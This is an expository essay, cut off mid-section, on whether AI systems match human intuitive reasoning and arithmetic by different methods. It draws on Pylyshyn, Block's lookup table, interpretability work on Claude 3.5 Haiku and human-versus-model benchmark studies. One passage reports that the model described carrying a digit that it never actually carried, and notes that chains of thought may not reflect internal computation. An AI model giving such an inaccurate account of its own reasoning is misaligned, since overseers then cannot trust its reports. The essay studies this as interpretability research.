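# Whether AI can match human intuitive reasoning without adding, planning and abstracting the way people do

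## What it means to match human reasoning by a different method

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many tasks that people do by adding, planning ahead or finding a general rule, and they often do them by different steps. For example, someone who learned column addition at school works out 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, keeping the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, also answers 95. It is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of its internal activity and found that it estimates the sum while separately working out the last digit, and then combines the two.

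Whether a model matches human reasoning depends on whether we compare scores, individual answers or steps. The choice matters a good deal for intuitive reasoning, where human steps are hardest to observe because people judge quickly and without working through steps they could report. It also matters for forecasts, because anyone who predicts that machines without human methods will fall short of human level is assuming that the score depends on the steps. Testing that prediction requires measuring the two separately.

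### Score, answers and procedure

Saying that a machine reasons as well as a person, or like one, can mean any of three things. The least demanding is matched performance, which means that the machine scores as well as people on a task, whatever its method and whatever mistakes it makes. Weak equivalence means that it gives the same outputs as people for the same inputs, including the same errors. Strong equivalence means that it also reaches those outputs by the same procedure.

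The terms "weak equivalence" and "strong equivalence" come from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who applied them to theories in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998). A theory is weakly equivalent to the person it models if it accounts only for the inputs and outputs seen in a laboratory, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm behind them. The terms can also describe an AI system if we treat the system itself as a candidate model of the person.

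Suppose a pupil gets 90 of 100 two-digit sums right and makes every mistake by forgetting to carry, so that 36 + 59 comes out as 85. A program that also gets 90 right, but whose wrong answers are always one too high in the last digit, matches the pupil's score but is not weakly equivalent to the pupil, because its errors are different. A second program that gives the same answer as the pupil to every sum, including the wrong ones, is weakly equivalent over those 100 sums. It could still work in binary, compute every sum correctly and then subtract 10 from ten of the answers. It would then not be strongly equivalent, because its method differs from the pupil's. A pocket calculator gets more sums right than the pupil and is equivalent in neither sense.

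The example also shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of method, because every sound way of adding gives 95. Mistakes rule out many more methods, since different procedures tend to go wrong in different places.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers which function the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents inputs and outputs and the steps it takes from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a sum, these would be the addition function, a procedure such as carrying, and the neurons or transistors. Strong equivalence means that two systems agree at the algorithmic level, even if their hardware differs. Weak equivalence means that they agree at the computational level, provided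 the function is the one the person really computes, including mistakes. Descriptions at Marr's computational level usually give the ideal function instead, but a pupil who forgets to carry is not, strictly, computing addition. Matched performance does not require agreement at any level, because two systems can get the same score while computing different functions.

Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, compares Marr's scheme with parallel ones from Allen Newell, John Anderson and Pylyshyn. Pylyshyn's levels are the physical, the symbolic and the semantic, which covers what a system's states represent. He illustrates them with a desk calculator. Faint printing has a physical explanation. If the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, the reason is its method. Rounding errors relate to what he calls the architecture,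 meaning the system's basic operations and the way it encodes and stores information. A computer that does arithmetic in binary has a different architecture from a schoolchild, so Pylyshyn argues that its correct answers explain nothing about how the child does sums.

Behaviour can still be evidence about procedure if experimenters measure more than the answers. Pylyshyn's main example is a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Subjects memorised a few letters, say G, A, F and T, then saw a single letter and pressed one button if it belonged to the set and another if it did not. Response time rose in a straight line with the size of the set, by about 70 milliseconds per letter in Pylyshyn's illustrative figures, which suggests that people check the letters one after another. If they stopped on finding a match, they would check on average only about half the set when the letter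 was present and all of it when it was absent, so each extra letter should add twice as much time when the letter was absent. Instead, it added the same amount in both cases. Pylyshyn concludes that people check the entire set even after they have found the letter, although it seems to them that they are not searching at all. He grants that some disagreement persists, but the accuracy of the answers could not have shown this much, since many procedures can tell whether T is among four letters.

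### Block's table machine

The notion of strong equivalence is useful only if different kinds of process can produce the same answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block devised a machine to show that even a process with no intelligence could produce the same answers as an intelligent one. The computer scientist John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block used the machine to argue against a view that descends from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to this view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not the trait that some people have more of than others.

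Block's machine converses by looking up its replies in a stored list of conversations. To make the list, a large and clever team starts with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. The team keeps the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, the team might simulate a definite personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

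Block's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, then whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so a complete list of the sensible ones is logically possible.
3. A machine that stores the list and looks up its replies has the capacity.
4. That machine is not intelligent. Its programmers thought of every reply beforehand, and the machine merely retrieves them.
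5. Therefore the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing that produces it.

Block calls the second half of the conclusion psychologism. His machine matches human performance in an hour's conversation. He concedes that it need not duplicate the responses of any actual person, but adds that its programmers could use a psychological theory to decide exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then be weakly equivalent to her for an hour, but not strongly equivalent, because she does not look up her replies on a tape.

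Block argues that a machine can be intelligent without thinking the way humans do. He imagines Martians whose behaviour nobody can tell from that of humans. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the underlying mechanisms differ throughout, as if two engineers had made different design choices at every step. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing but does not require any particular kind. He thinks the lookup table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he cannot say much more about it. Alan Turing made a related point in 1950, which Block quotes. A man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might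 do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass for a man. Turing called this a very strong objection to his test, but thought it did not matter if a machine could pass.

Some critics reply that any computer program has only the intelligence of its programmers, so premise 4 would deny intelligence to every machine. Block answers that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, however it acquired those mechanisms, just as a child does. But any clever pun the table machine makes is one that a programmer thought of and wrote down. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence of his own brilliance.

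The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to repair the definition by requiring that the sensible replies come from a method that averts an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block replies that this is a condition on internal processing, so it already concedes psychologism. He adds that it is unclear whether the method must avoid the explosion altogether or only delay it for long enough. Human thought may only delay it, in which case the stricter reading would make people unintelligent. Under the looser reading, some version of the table might qualify as intelligent.

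In a different reply, Copeland and Proudfoot (2009) hold that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks, so a machine that could not exist in the actual world is not a counterexample. This reply does not address Block's argument against anyone who does define thinking by performance in the test.

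The computer scientist Drew McDermott makes the most direct attack on premise 4. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he asks where the table came from. If cognitive science one day produces a working computational model of a human mind, automatic program transformations, like those that speed up software, could in principle turn that model into a table of its responses without anybody writing the replies. McDermott argues that we should grant this optimised version whatever mental states we grant the model. Block had anticipated part of this argument, writing that a table produced by cosmic accident, with no programmers behind it, would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as elementary. The two therefore disagree about what to compare with a person, and no experiment is likely to settle the matter. Block would compare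 the look-up that takes place during the conversation, while McDermott would compare the whole table, including the work that went into it.

### How large the table would have to be

Block considers the objection that his machine would be too large to exist. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes (arbitrarily, as he says) that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's test contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence. He adds that it might even be physically possible, for instance if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible and so sets no limit on storage. But its size rules it out when the question is about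 systems that people can actually build.

Addition makes the point with less room for dispute, because everyone agrees on the right answers. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), describes a room whose occupant cannot add. Visitors hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the occupant looks up each total in a book with one entry for every possible list. There are 10^10 possibilities for each number, so the book needs 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Even a table of the sums of any two ten-digit numbers needs 10^20 entries, which Levesque in 2009 put at about the limit of what anyone could build. Each sum takes about 35 bits to store, so the table would fill more than 400 million terabytes.

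Levesque then gives the occupant a second book, hardly more than a pamphlet. It contains a table of 100 entries for adding single digits and a few short procedures for working through the columns from right to left and carrying, which together handle all 10^200 lists. Levesque maintains that the occupant is adding, even if he or she has no idea that the marks stand for numbers, whereas the user of the first book only looks things up. He remarks that Block's "sufficiently large" table would have to be impossibly large for all but tiny inputs.

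A table of memorized replies could also cover only seconds of conversation before it became too large to store. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that English speech carries about 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits per second. A table that covers every possible conversation of *t* seconds then needs about 2^(16.7*t*) bits, so the longest test it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size. A table as large as the universe, storing one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10^-35 metres on a side), could cover 37 seconds. This falls to 27 seconds if signals must also cross the table no faster than light. A universe ten times as old, and correspondingly larger, would add about 0.6 seconds to the 37. A sphere one mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds.

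Language models are far smaller than any of these tables. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, notes that high-performing ones have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learn from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every token in a ten-trillion-token training text were a complete worked sum of two ten-digit numbers, with no repeats, the text would cover one in ten million of the possible sums. Rothschild argues that there is also not enough text in the world for a model to hold conversations using only stored replies. Even a model that did answer with a stored passage would have to choose a fitting one, which he regards as a hard inference problem in its own right.

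The argument from size cannot rule out a lookup table for sums as small as 36 + 59. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a model with billions of parameters could easily store the answer to every one of them, so only evidence from inside the model can settle whether it does. The argument also cannot rule out a mixture of stored answers and heuristics, which are partial rules that give the right answer for some inputs and not for others. Block himself suggested that a machine with a modest number of stored replies and a bag of such tricks might do as well as most people in conversation. A system that answers correctly over a range far too large to store must have some procedure more compact than a table, but the argument does not show whether that procedure is one general rule or a hundred partial ones, or whether a person would recognise it.

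### Which human method?

Strong equivalence requires a machine to use the same procedure as people, but people seldom all use the same one. To add 36 and 59, one adult carries, another adds 60 to 36 and subtracts 1, and a third adds 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and then the two results. Even the smallest steps may differ from person to person. Levesque says that most people memorised single-digit multiplication as a list of facts, but that adding single digits feels to him like moving from left to right along a number line.

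The same person may also use different procedures depending on what they take the task to be. Pylyshyn describes an experiment in which the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn had subjects memorise a map, picture it, focus on one landmark and press a button once they could "see" another. Subjects took longer when the two landmarks were further apart on the map, and many researchers inferred that mental images are laid out in something like space. Pylyshyn's group then showed subjects a real map with a light at each landmark. Switching on one light turned off the others. When subjects imagined this map and pressed a button once they could "see" the newly lit landmark, they took no longer for large distances than for small ones. They could choose whether to sweep across the image or jump to the next landmark. A researcher comparing a machine with the way people consult a mental map would therefore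 get different results depending on which group's instructions the people followed.

Whether two systems use the same method can depend on how finely one describes it. Cognitive psychologists usually explain an ability by breaking it into simpler functions, and those into simpler ones again. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, describes the results as flow diagrams whose smallest boxes are operations built into the system. One can describe column addition as "adds the ones, then the tens with any carry", or go further and ask whether the person recalls that 6 and 9 make 15 or counts up to it. Lindsey and colleagues observe that Claude 3.5 Haiku, like many people, has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, but uses its entries differently from the school method. Its method would therefore seem human to someone who looked only at the memorised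 table, but not to someone who looked at the whole procedure.

According to Pylyshyn, a description of how a system reasons should go down to the basic operations of its architecture and no further. Nobody has settled what those operations are in people, a problem he calls the most fundamental in cognitive science. Until someone does, a claim that a machine does or does not work "the way humans do" is definite only if it specifies which people, under which instructions and at what level of detail.

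### Two kinds of system, and how researchers look inside them

Researchers have partly traced how two kinds of AI system do tasks that people do. Both are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them.

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. The models discussed here are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and the other layers process information at each position. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the model adds to the text before running again. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can therefore work towards an answer both in the numerical activity within a forward pass, which no reader sees,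 and in the text of a chain of thought, which later passes take as input. A model's written account of its reasoning need not match what happened within the forward pass. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, although it had not computed the sum that way.

The other kind of system is an agent, a program that acts in some environment, e.g., by pushing boxes around a puzzle. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward for what it achieves, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The learning is model-free if the agent learns from reward alone, without a built-in simulator of its actions' consequences or a built-in search procedure. Search means comparing several possible sequences of future actions before choosing one. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for Go and other board games, does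 have search built in: it combines a neural network with a conventional search program, as Rothschild points out. A model-free agent has no such program, so if it appears to look ahead, one has to find out what its network is doing.

Researchers can study a network's internal activity with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity out of that activity, such as the square on which a box will end up. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activity carries information about the quantity, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes as their account predicts.

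Lindsey and colleagues used an intervention to test how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answers "Austin", which it might have memorised or might reach by first identifying Texas and then its capital. The researchers suppressed patterns of activity that seemed to represent Texas and substituted the patterns for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that answer, so the intermediate step is real, although the researchers also found a direct shortcut operating alongside it.

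The evidence about the procedures people use comes mostly from response times, errors, eye movements and what people report while they work. Pylyshyn warns that people sometimes report what they think they did instead of what they did, but he is confident that enough clever measurements of this sort can identify a procedure. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* disputes this. It argues that no such evidence can favour one computational model over its rivals unless the states in the models correspond systematically to states of the brain, and concludes that researchers have to study human procedures and the brain together.

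The evidence about networks is more direct but far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues study a simplified replacement for the model and check its predictions by intervening on the original. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The cases they publish are the successes, and they say that even in those cases they capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

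## Intuitive reasoning in people and in language models

People reason intuitively when they reach a judgement quickly, without working through steps they could report. Most people can tell at once that a glass is more likely to break on tile than on carpet, but would struggle to say how they worked it out. Deliberation takes time and effort, and people can usually recount some of the steps afterwards. Psychologists often call intuition system 1 and deliberation system 2.

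Common sense is knowledge of how objects and people ordinarily behave, which people can apply quickly or slowly. Someone who ponders for half a minute whether a guest in a story meant to insult the host is using common sense, but not intuition. A doctor who recognises a rare rash at a glance is using intuition, but it draws on medical knowledge rather than common sense. Guessing can be as quick as intuition, but a guess does not draw on the details of the question. A person who guesses between two answers will be right about half the time and will often switch when asked again, whereas people tend to repeat their intuitive answers, even when those are wrong.

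### The forward pass as a counterpart of intuition

The nearest thing to an intuition in a language model seems to be a forward pass, because the text goes through the network's layers only once and in one direction. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) calls this process system-1-like. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, told Reese in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (2023) that such models can only "intuit the next word in a sentence".

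The three researchers tested the idea with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if the lilies on a lake double in number every day and cover it in 10 days, when do they cover half of it? The answer is 9 days, but many people say 5. The researchers wrote 150 new questions of this general kind, so that they could not have been in the models' training data, and gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models released up to 2023. People answered 38% correctly and gave the tempting answer to 55%. The earliest models mostly produced nonsense. The larger GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 answered 96% correctly.

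Most of ChatGPT-4's answers included a chain of thought, so its score did not measure intuition alone. But when the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, it still got 88% right in 2023, far more than people did on the same questions. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that it had acquired good intuitions from similar problems. In support, they show that GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on questions like the one about lilies rose from 12% to 92% after seven worked examples. However, subtracting one from the total time answers every question of that type, so the model may have learned this shortcut rather than how exponential growth works.

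Even when these older models made as many mistakes as people, they did not make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* describes a similar study of models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in which the questions people found hardest were not necessarily the hardest for the models. Most of the models also scored either far better or far worse than people.

The comparison between a forward pass and an intuition has limits. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* points out that someone reading a story has to remember the beginning while reading the end, whereas a language model has access to all of the text at once. A forward pass also goes through the same layers however hard the question is, while the time people take to make quick judgements varies. In Sternberg's experiment, people took longer to answer when they had more letters to remember.

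A language model also has no second system to switch to when a problem needs more thought. Its chain of thought is only a series of forward passes, which Hagendorff and colleagues liken to a person working with a notepad. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* is more sceptical, and holds that models are good at system-1 thinking but only imitate system 2. One of its examples is GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son was. GPT-4 predates the models trained to reason at length.

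A person's quick answer can reasonably be compared with the answer a model gives without a chain of thought, even if the model takes hidden steps. Intuition, as defined above, excludes only steps that one can report. Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin partly by identifying Texas within its forward pass, but Sternberg's subjects also seem to have searched through a list without noticing. The comparison should still take into account that the model had no trouble holding the question in memory.

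In a preprint of their study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) wrote that actual intuitions "obviously never occur as a mechanism" inside the models. But they had measured only the models' answers, and settling the point would require looking at what happens inside them.

### Everyday questions about cause and effect

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared the answers of 142 people and 46 language models, and then looked inside the models. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday events in 11 categories. Each question had a blank and two possible completions. Participants read the scenario, pressed a key to see the options and chose the more likely one. Some questions were about the outcome of an event and others about its cause. In "Ali bumps the BLANK. The glass breaks", for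 example, the options were "lamp" and "glass".

People got 71% right, where guessing would have given 50%. Their accuracy depended heavily on details that should not have mattered:

| What the question tests | Example, with the correct answer | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| An event that changes an object's state | Ali pours water into an empty cup. The cup is wet. | 92% |
| An event that leaves its state alone | An empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. The glass stays dry. | 79% |
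| An action that moves something | Ali tilts the right side of a seesaw down. The left side goes up. | 88% |
| An action that leaves its position alone | Ali is behind a statue and turns around. Ali is still behind it. | 70% |
| Front, back, left and right, with distant places | Ali faces away from Chicago and turns 180 degrees. Chicago is now in front. | 75% |
| The same, with nearby objects | A painting is to Ali's left. Ali turns left. It is now in front. | 67% |
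| Compass directions, with distant places | Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. It is still north. | 64% |
| The same, with nearby objects | A painting is north of Ali. Ali turns around. It is still north. | 58% |

The strongest models did better than people. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, scored 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%. But Gemma 4 12B, a much smaller Google model that scored only 61%, best predicted which questions people would get right. Across the 22 combinations of category and question format, how strongly it favoured the correct completion over the wrong one had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The match within a single category was only moderate, but in 15 of the 22 combinations the model predicted an individual's answers about as well as the other participants' answers did.

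On this test, therefore, a model could perform as well as people or better without being weakly equivalent to them. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 outscored people partly by avoiding errors that people make, so their answers were less like people's. Gemma 4 12B had trouble with the same kinds of question as people but made more errors overall. The larger Gemma 4 31B scored about as well as people.

The human errors do not look like guesses. The researchers showed a second group of participants some of the questions again later in the session, including those they had got wrong. A participant who had missed a question the first time was almost four times as likely to miss it the second time. Some participants also wrote explanations defending their wrong answers.

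### What makes the models' answers resemble people's

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that produced the resemblance. They examined attention heads (also called neurons in the paper), the separate units of an attention layer. A head might respond to the relation that decides the answer, such as "north of", or to the things mentioned, such as a painting.

To separate the two, the researchers wrote six variants of each question. Three changed the relation and with it the correct answer, for example by turning "north of" into "south of". The other three changed only an irrelevant detail, for example by turning the painting into a mountain. The researchers ran the model on the original question but replaced the activity of one head with its activity on a variant. They then measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct answer:

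effect = (score of correct answer − score of wrong answer, original run) − (the same difference, with the head's activity replaced)

A head counted as abstract if its average effect was larger when its activity came from the variants with a different relation than when it came from the variants that changed a detail. Heads with the opposite pattern counted as content-sensitive. Gemma 4 12B had heads of both kinds.

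Next, the researchers trained probes to predict human accuracy on each question from the heads' activity. Content-sensitive heads predicted it better than abstract ones. With six or more heads of each kind, the content-sensitive heads accounted for 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variation in human accuracy. The advantage shrank to between 0.3 and 5 points once the researchers controlled for the type of question and simple statistics about the wording.

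When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads by setting their output to zero, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the most abstract heads reduced the resemblance less, even less than switching off the same number of heads at random. The pattern held across 15 models. Removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so these heads contributed much to correct answers as well as to human-like mistakes.

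Two features of the method make the comparison less reliable. Content-sensitive heads tend to lie in earlier layers, where damage affects everything later layers compute, and choosing the comparison heads at random did not control for this. The researchers also ranked heads by the difference between each head's two average effects, so a head that responds strongly to both the relation and the details would appear on neither list and could end up among the random ones. This may be why removing random heads did more harm than removing abstract ones.

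### Do people reason from abstract world models?

Many cognitive scientists hold that people use world models, internal representations that preserve the structure of a situation, to make everyday judgements. Someone with the right world model for compass directions knows that turning around never changes whether an object is to the north. This should hold for any object, because "north of" means the same whatever it connects. Critics who say that language models merely match patterns often assume that people do better because they reason in this abstract way.

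Studdiford and Lupyan's results weaken that assumption. In a follow-up, they changed only the object in a question. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when the coffee was replaced with stew. A world model that tracked only where the food was would have produced the same answer both times. The researchers conclude that people, like the language models, rely heavily on patterns tied to the particular content. They add that this may suit everyday life, where the particulars usually matter.

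The researchers' conclusion about people is less secure than their conclusion about the models, because they could intervene only on the models, and similar errors alone do not establish strong equivalence. The stew question also has a reasonable alternative reading. People seldom mention a stove unless it matters, and stew usually sits on one, so a listener may assume that Ali is heating the stew. When more than 99% of participants choose the same "wrong" answer, they may share an interpretation rather than fail to reason. The researchers acknowledge some ambiguity in their questions.

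A broader objection is that poor performance can hide competence. People may have an abstract model of compass directions but fail to use it because of the test's format, the question's wording or a lapse of attention. The study provides some support for this. People often failed to say that soup on a table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove. But when told that the soup had got colder and asked where it was, they usually answered correctly that it was on the table, so they evidently knew enough to connect the two. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that the errors are too consistent, and too easy to predict from a language model, to be lapses. This answers the objection about inattention, but it doesn't rule out a consistent obstacle, such as a question that most people misread in the same way. The researchers accept that people can form abstract models and can step back and correct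 such a mistake. Comparisons between people and machines generally face this problem, because a score may not show what a system is capable of.

Even on a cautious reading, this matters for the forecast that machines without human methods will fall short. If people do not use an abstract world model when they quickly judge what happens to a glass or a bowl of soup, a machine without one lacks nothing people rely on for that task. It might still lack something people use when they slow down.

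### Physical and social common sense in INTUIT

In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues start from the opposite view, that people have intuitive theories, which are general ways of predicting events from things they cannot directly observe, such as an object's weight or another person's goals. Their test consists of short stories, each followed by a question with four possible answers. In one story, somebody either puts a glass ornament down gently or drops it, and the reader has to predict what happens. Because the rest of the story stays the same, any difference in accuracy between the two versions should come from the inference itself. Some stories require a second inference, such as whether the owner will be upset, which depends on the ornament's value.

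The researchers generated 5,760 story versions from 24 templates and compared 147 people with four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. In stories that required one inference, people scored about 86% under the baseline conditions. GPT-4o was 3.4 percentage points less accurate than people overall, and the smaller models were less accurate still. All four models fell further behind people when the answer depended on what an object was for or what a person intended, but they did relatively well on people's feelings. In stories that required two inferences, human accuracy dropped to about 70% at baseline and lower in the harder conditions, and GPT-4o did at least as well as people overall.

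INTUIT found that people outperformed models on single inferences, but the models it tested are now well out of date. It is also unclear how much of the gap came from inference. The researchers gave the models separate questions on background knowledge, such as which objects in a story were fragile, and GPT-4o answered only 59% correctly. They did not give people these questions, assuming that adults would find them too easy. A model that fails to identify an ornament as fragile may not predict that it will break, even if it reasons well about falling objects.

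The test also measures common sense more than intuition in the sense of quick judgement. Prunty and colleagues required a median response time of at least 20 seconds to exclude careless participants. Participants must have spent much of that time reading, but they also had time to deliberate. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) gave two reasoning models questions from INTUIT and five other tasks. The models produced their longest chains of thought on the "intuitive" questions, longer than those for arithmetic or formal logic.

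### Where intuition gives way to deliberation

When people and models take time over a problem, researchers can compare how much work each puts in. Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared them on seven types of problem, including sums, INTUIT stories and puzzles about coloured grids. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how they timed people's answers and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. According to Hu and Wang, the correlation between people's times and DeepSeek-R1's token counts averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 between types, although the second figure is based on only seven points.

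The relationship also appears on other tasks. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (Davidson, 2025) found it in decisions about what to remove from online platforms. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people to choose the better of two possible explanations for everyday events. After adjusting for question length, Arthur found that the correlation between human time and tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models and was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning. The difference between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant, so learned deliberation may explain less of the match than it first appears to.

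The extra tokens may not serve the same purpose as a person's extra time. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of one model's chain of thought and removed it in one condition. Accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data to write more about problems that look hard. Hu and Wang also found that the model's effort setting made little difference, but they disagree with this explanation. In 47 of 48 comparisons, their models wrote more for the harder version of an arithmetic problem, such as one with three numbers instead of two, which general wordiness would not explain. However, a habit of writing more about harder sums might explain it, and Vankov and colleagues' result suggests that the model did not need the extra text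 to find the answer in most of their tasks.

Wang (2026) reanalysed de Varda's data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On INTUIT, people spent about 10% longer on successful attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' successful chains of thought were roughly a quarter shorter than their failed ones. The gap between people and models was statistically significant, and larger on visual puzzles. People seem to give up early on some problems they cannot solve, while models keep writing. However, each model answered each question only once, so the figure for models compares different models rather than repeated attempts by the same one.

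Extra deliberation can also make performance worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on six kinds of task that people do worse at when they deliberate. Using a chain of thought made the models worse at only three of them.

People's and models' reasoning differs more in content than in length. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li et al., 2025) analysed 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud, marking where each contained any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, working backwards from a goal or forming a general rule. People used more abstraction and more often thought about the concepts behind a problem. Models mostly reasoned forward step by step from the facts they had, and they used a narrower range of strategies on open-ended problems, where a wider range was associated with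 success.

This is compatible with the findings on time and tokens. The correlation between them shows that problems that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens, but it does not show that people and models solve them in the same way. The evidence on structure is also limited, because there are only 54 recordings and neither speech nor a chain of thought is a complete record of how a person or model reached an answer.

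Some of the difference between people and models arises because models don't use all of their reasoning abilities unprompted. When Kargupta and colleagues gave models an outline of the reasoning that tended to succeed on a given type of problem, performance on complex problems rose by up to 66.7%. For a diagnosis problem, the outline might be to choose an approach and then consider the concepts involved before looking for causes.

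People who talk through a difficult problem are deliberating, and they may well use abstract rules that play little part in their quick judgements. The greater abstraction in the human recordings therefore may not conflict with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that people are swayed by whether the food on the table is coffee or stew. A model could then match people's quick judgements without the abstractions but still need them, or some substitute, for problems that people solve slowly.

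## Addition in people and in language models

Most adults instantly recall that 6 + 9 = 15, but they have to work out 36 + 59 and can usually say how they did it. A language model can answer either question in a single forward pass. Researchers have traced in unusual detail how models add, because every addition problem has one right answer and they can generate as many problems as they like.

### How people add

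Children first add by counting. To add 3 and 5, a young child may count out three fingers, then five more, and then all eight. Older children start from the larger number, 5, and count 6, 7, 8. With practice they memorize the answers, and adults seem to recall most sums of two single digits. The main evidence comes from response times. Adults take slightly longer over 8 + 7 than over 2 + 3, and they answer doubles such as 6 + 6 faster than other sums of similar size. Many psychologists think adults answer small sums faster because they have practiced them more. Others suspect that adults still count through some small sums, but too fast to notice. On either view the answer is intuitive, because adults cannot report any steps.

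Larger sums need a procedure. One way to add 36 and 59 is to regroup them as 36 + 60 − 1. This takes little effort, but it depends on noticing that 59 is close to 60, and it would not help much with 34 + 53. Adding the tens and units separately works for any pair of numbers, but people have to remember the 80 from 30 + 50 while they add 6 and 9.

Adding in written columns removes most of the burden on memory. With two numbers, the carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and with three numbers it is never more than 2. The carry is also all a column needs from the columns to its right, so each column of a ten-digit sum is no harder than a column of a two-digit one.

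A language model writes its answer in the opposite direction, from left to right. Some models treat any number up to 999 as one token, so they produce 95 in a single step. Others write one digit at a time. If these models answer without writing out any working, they must account for the carry when they write the 9 in 95, before they have written the 5.

### Numbers as angles

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The simplest way to represent 36 in that list would be as a size, like a length on a ruler. Adding would then be easy in principle, but a small error in the list would make 95 hard to tell from 94 or 96. Language models seem to represent a number's size, but they also represent its position on each of several circles.

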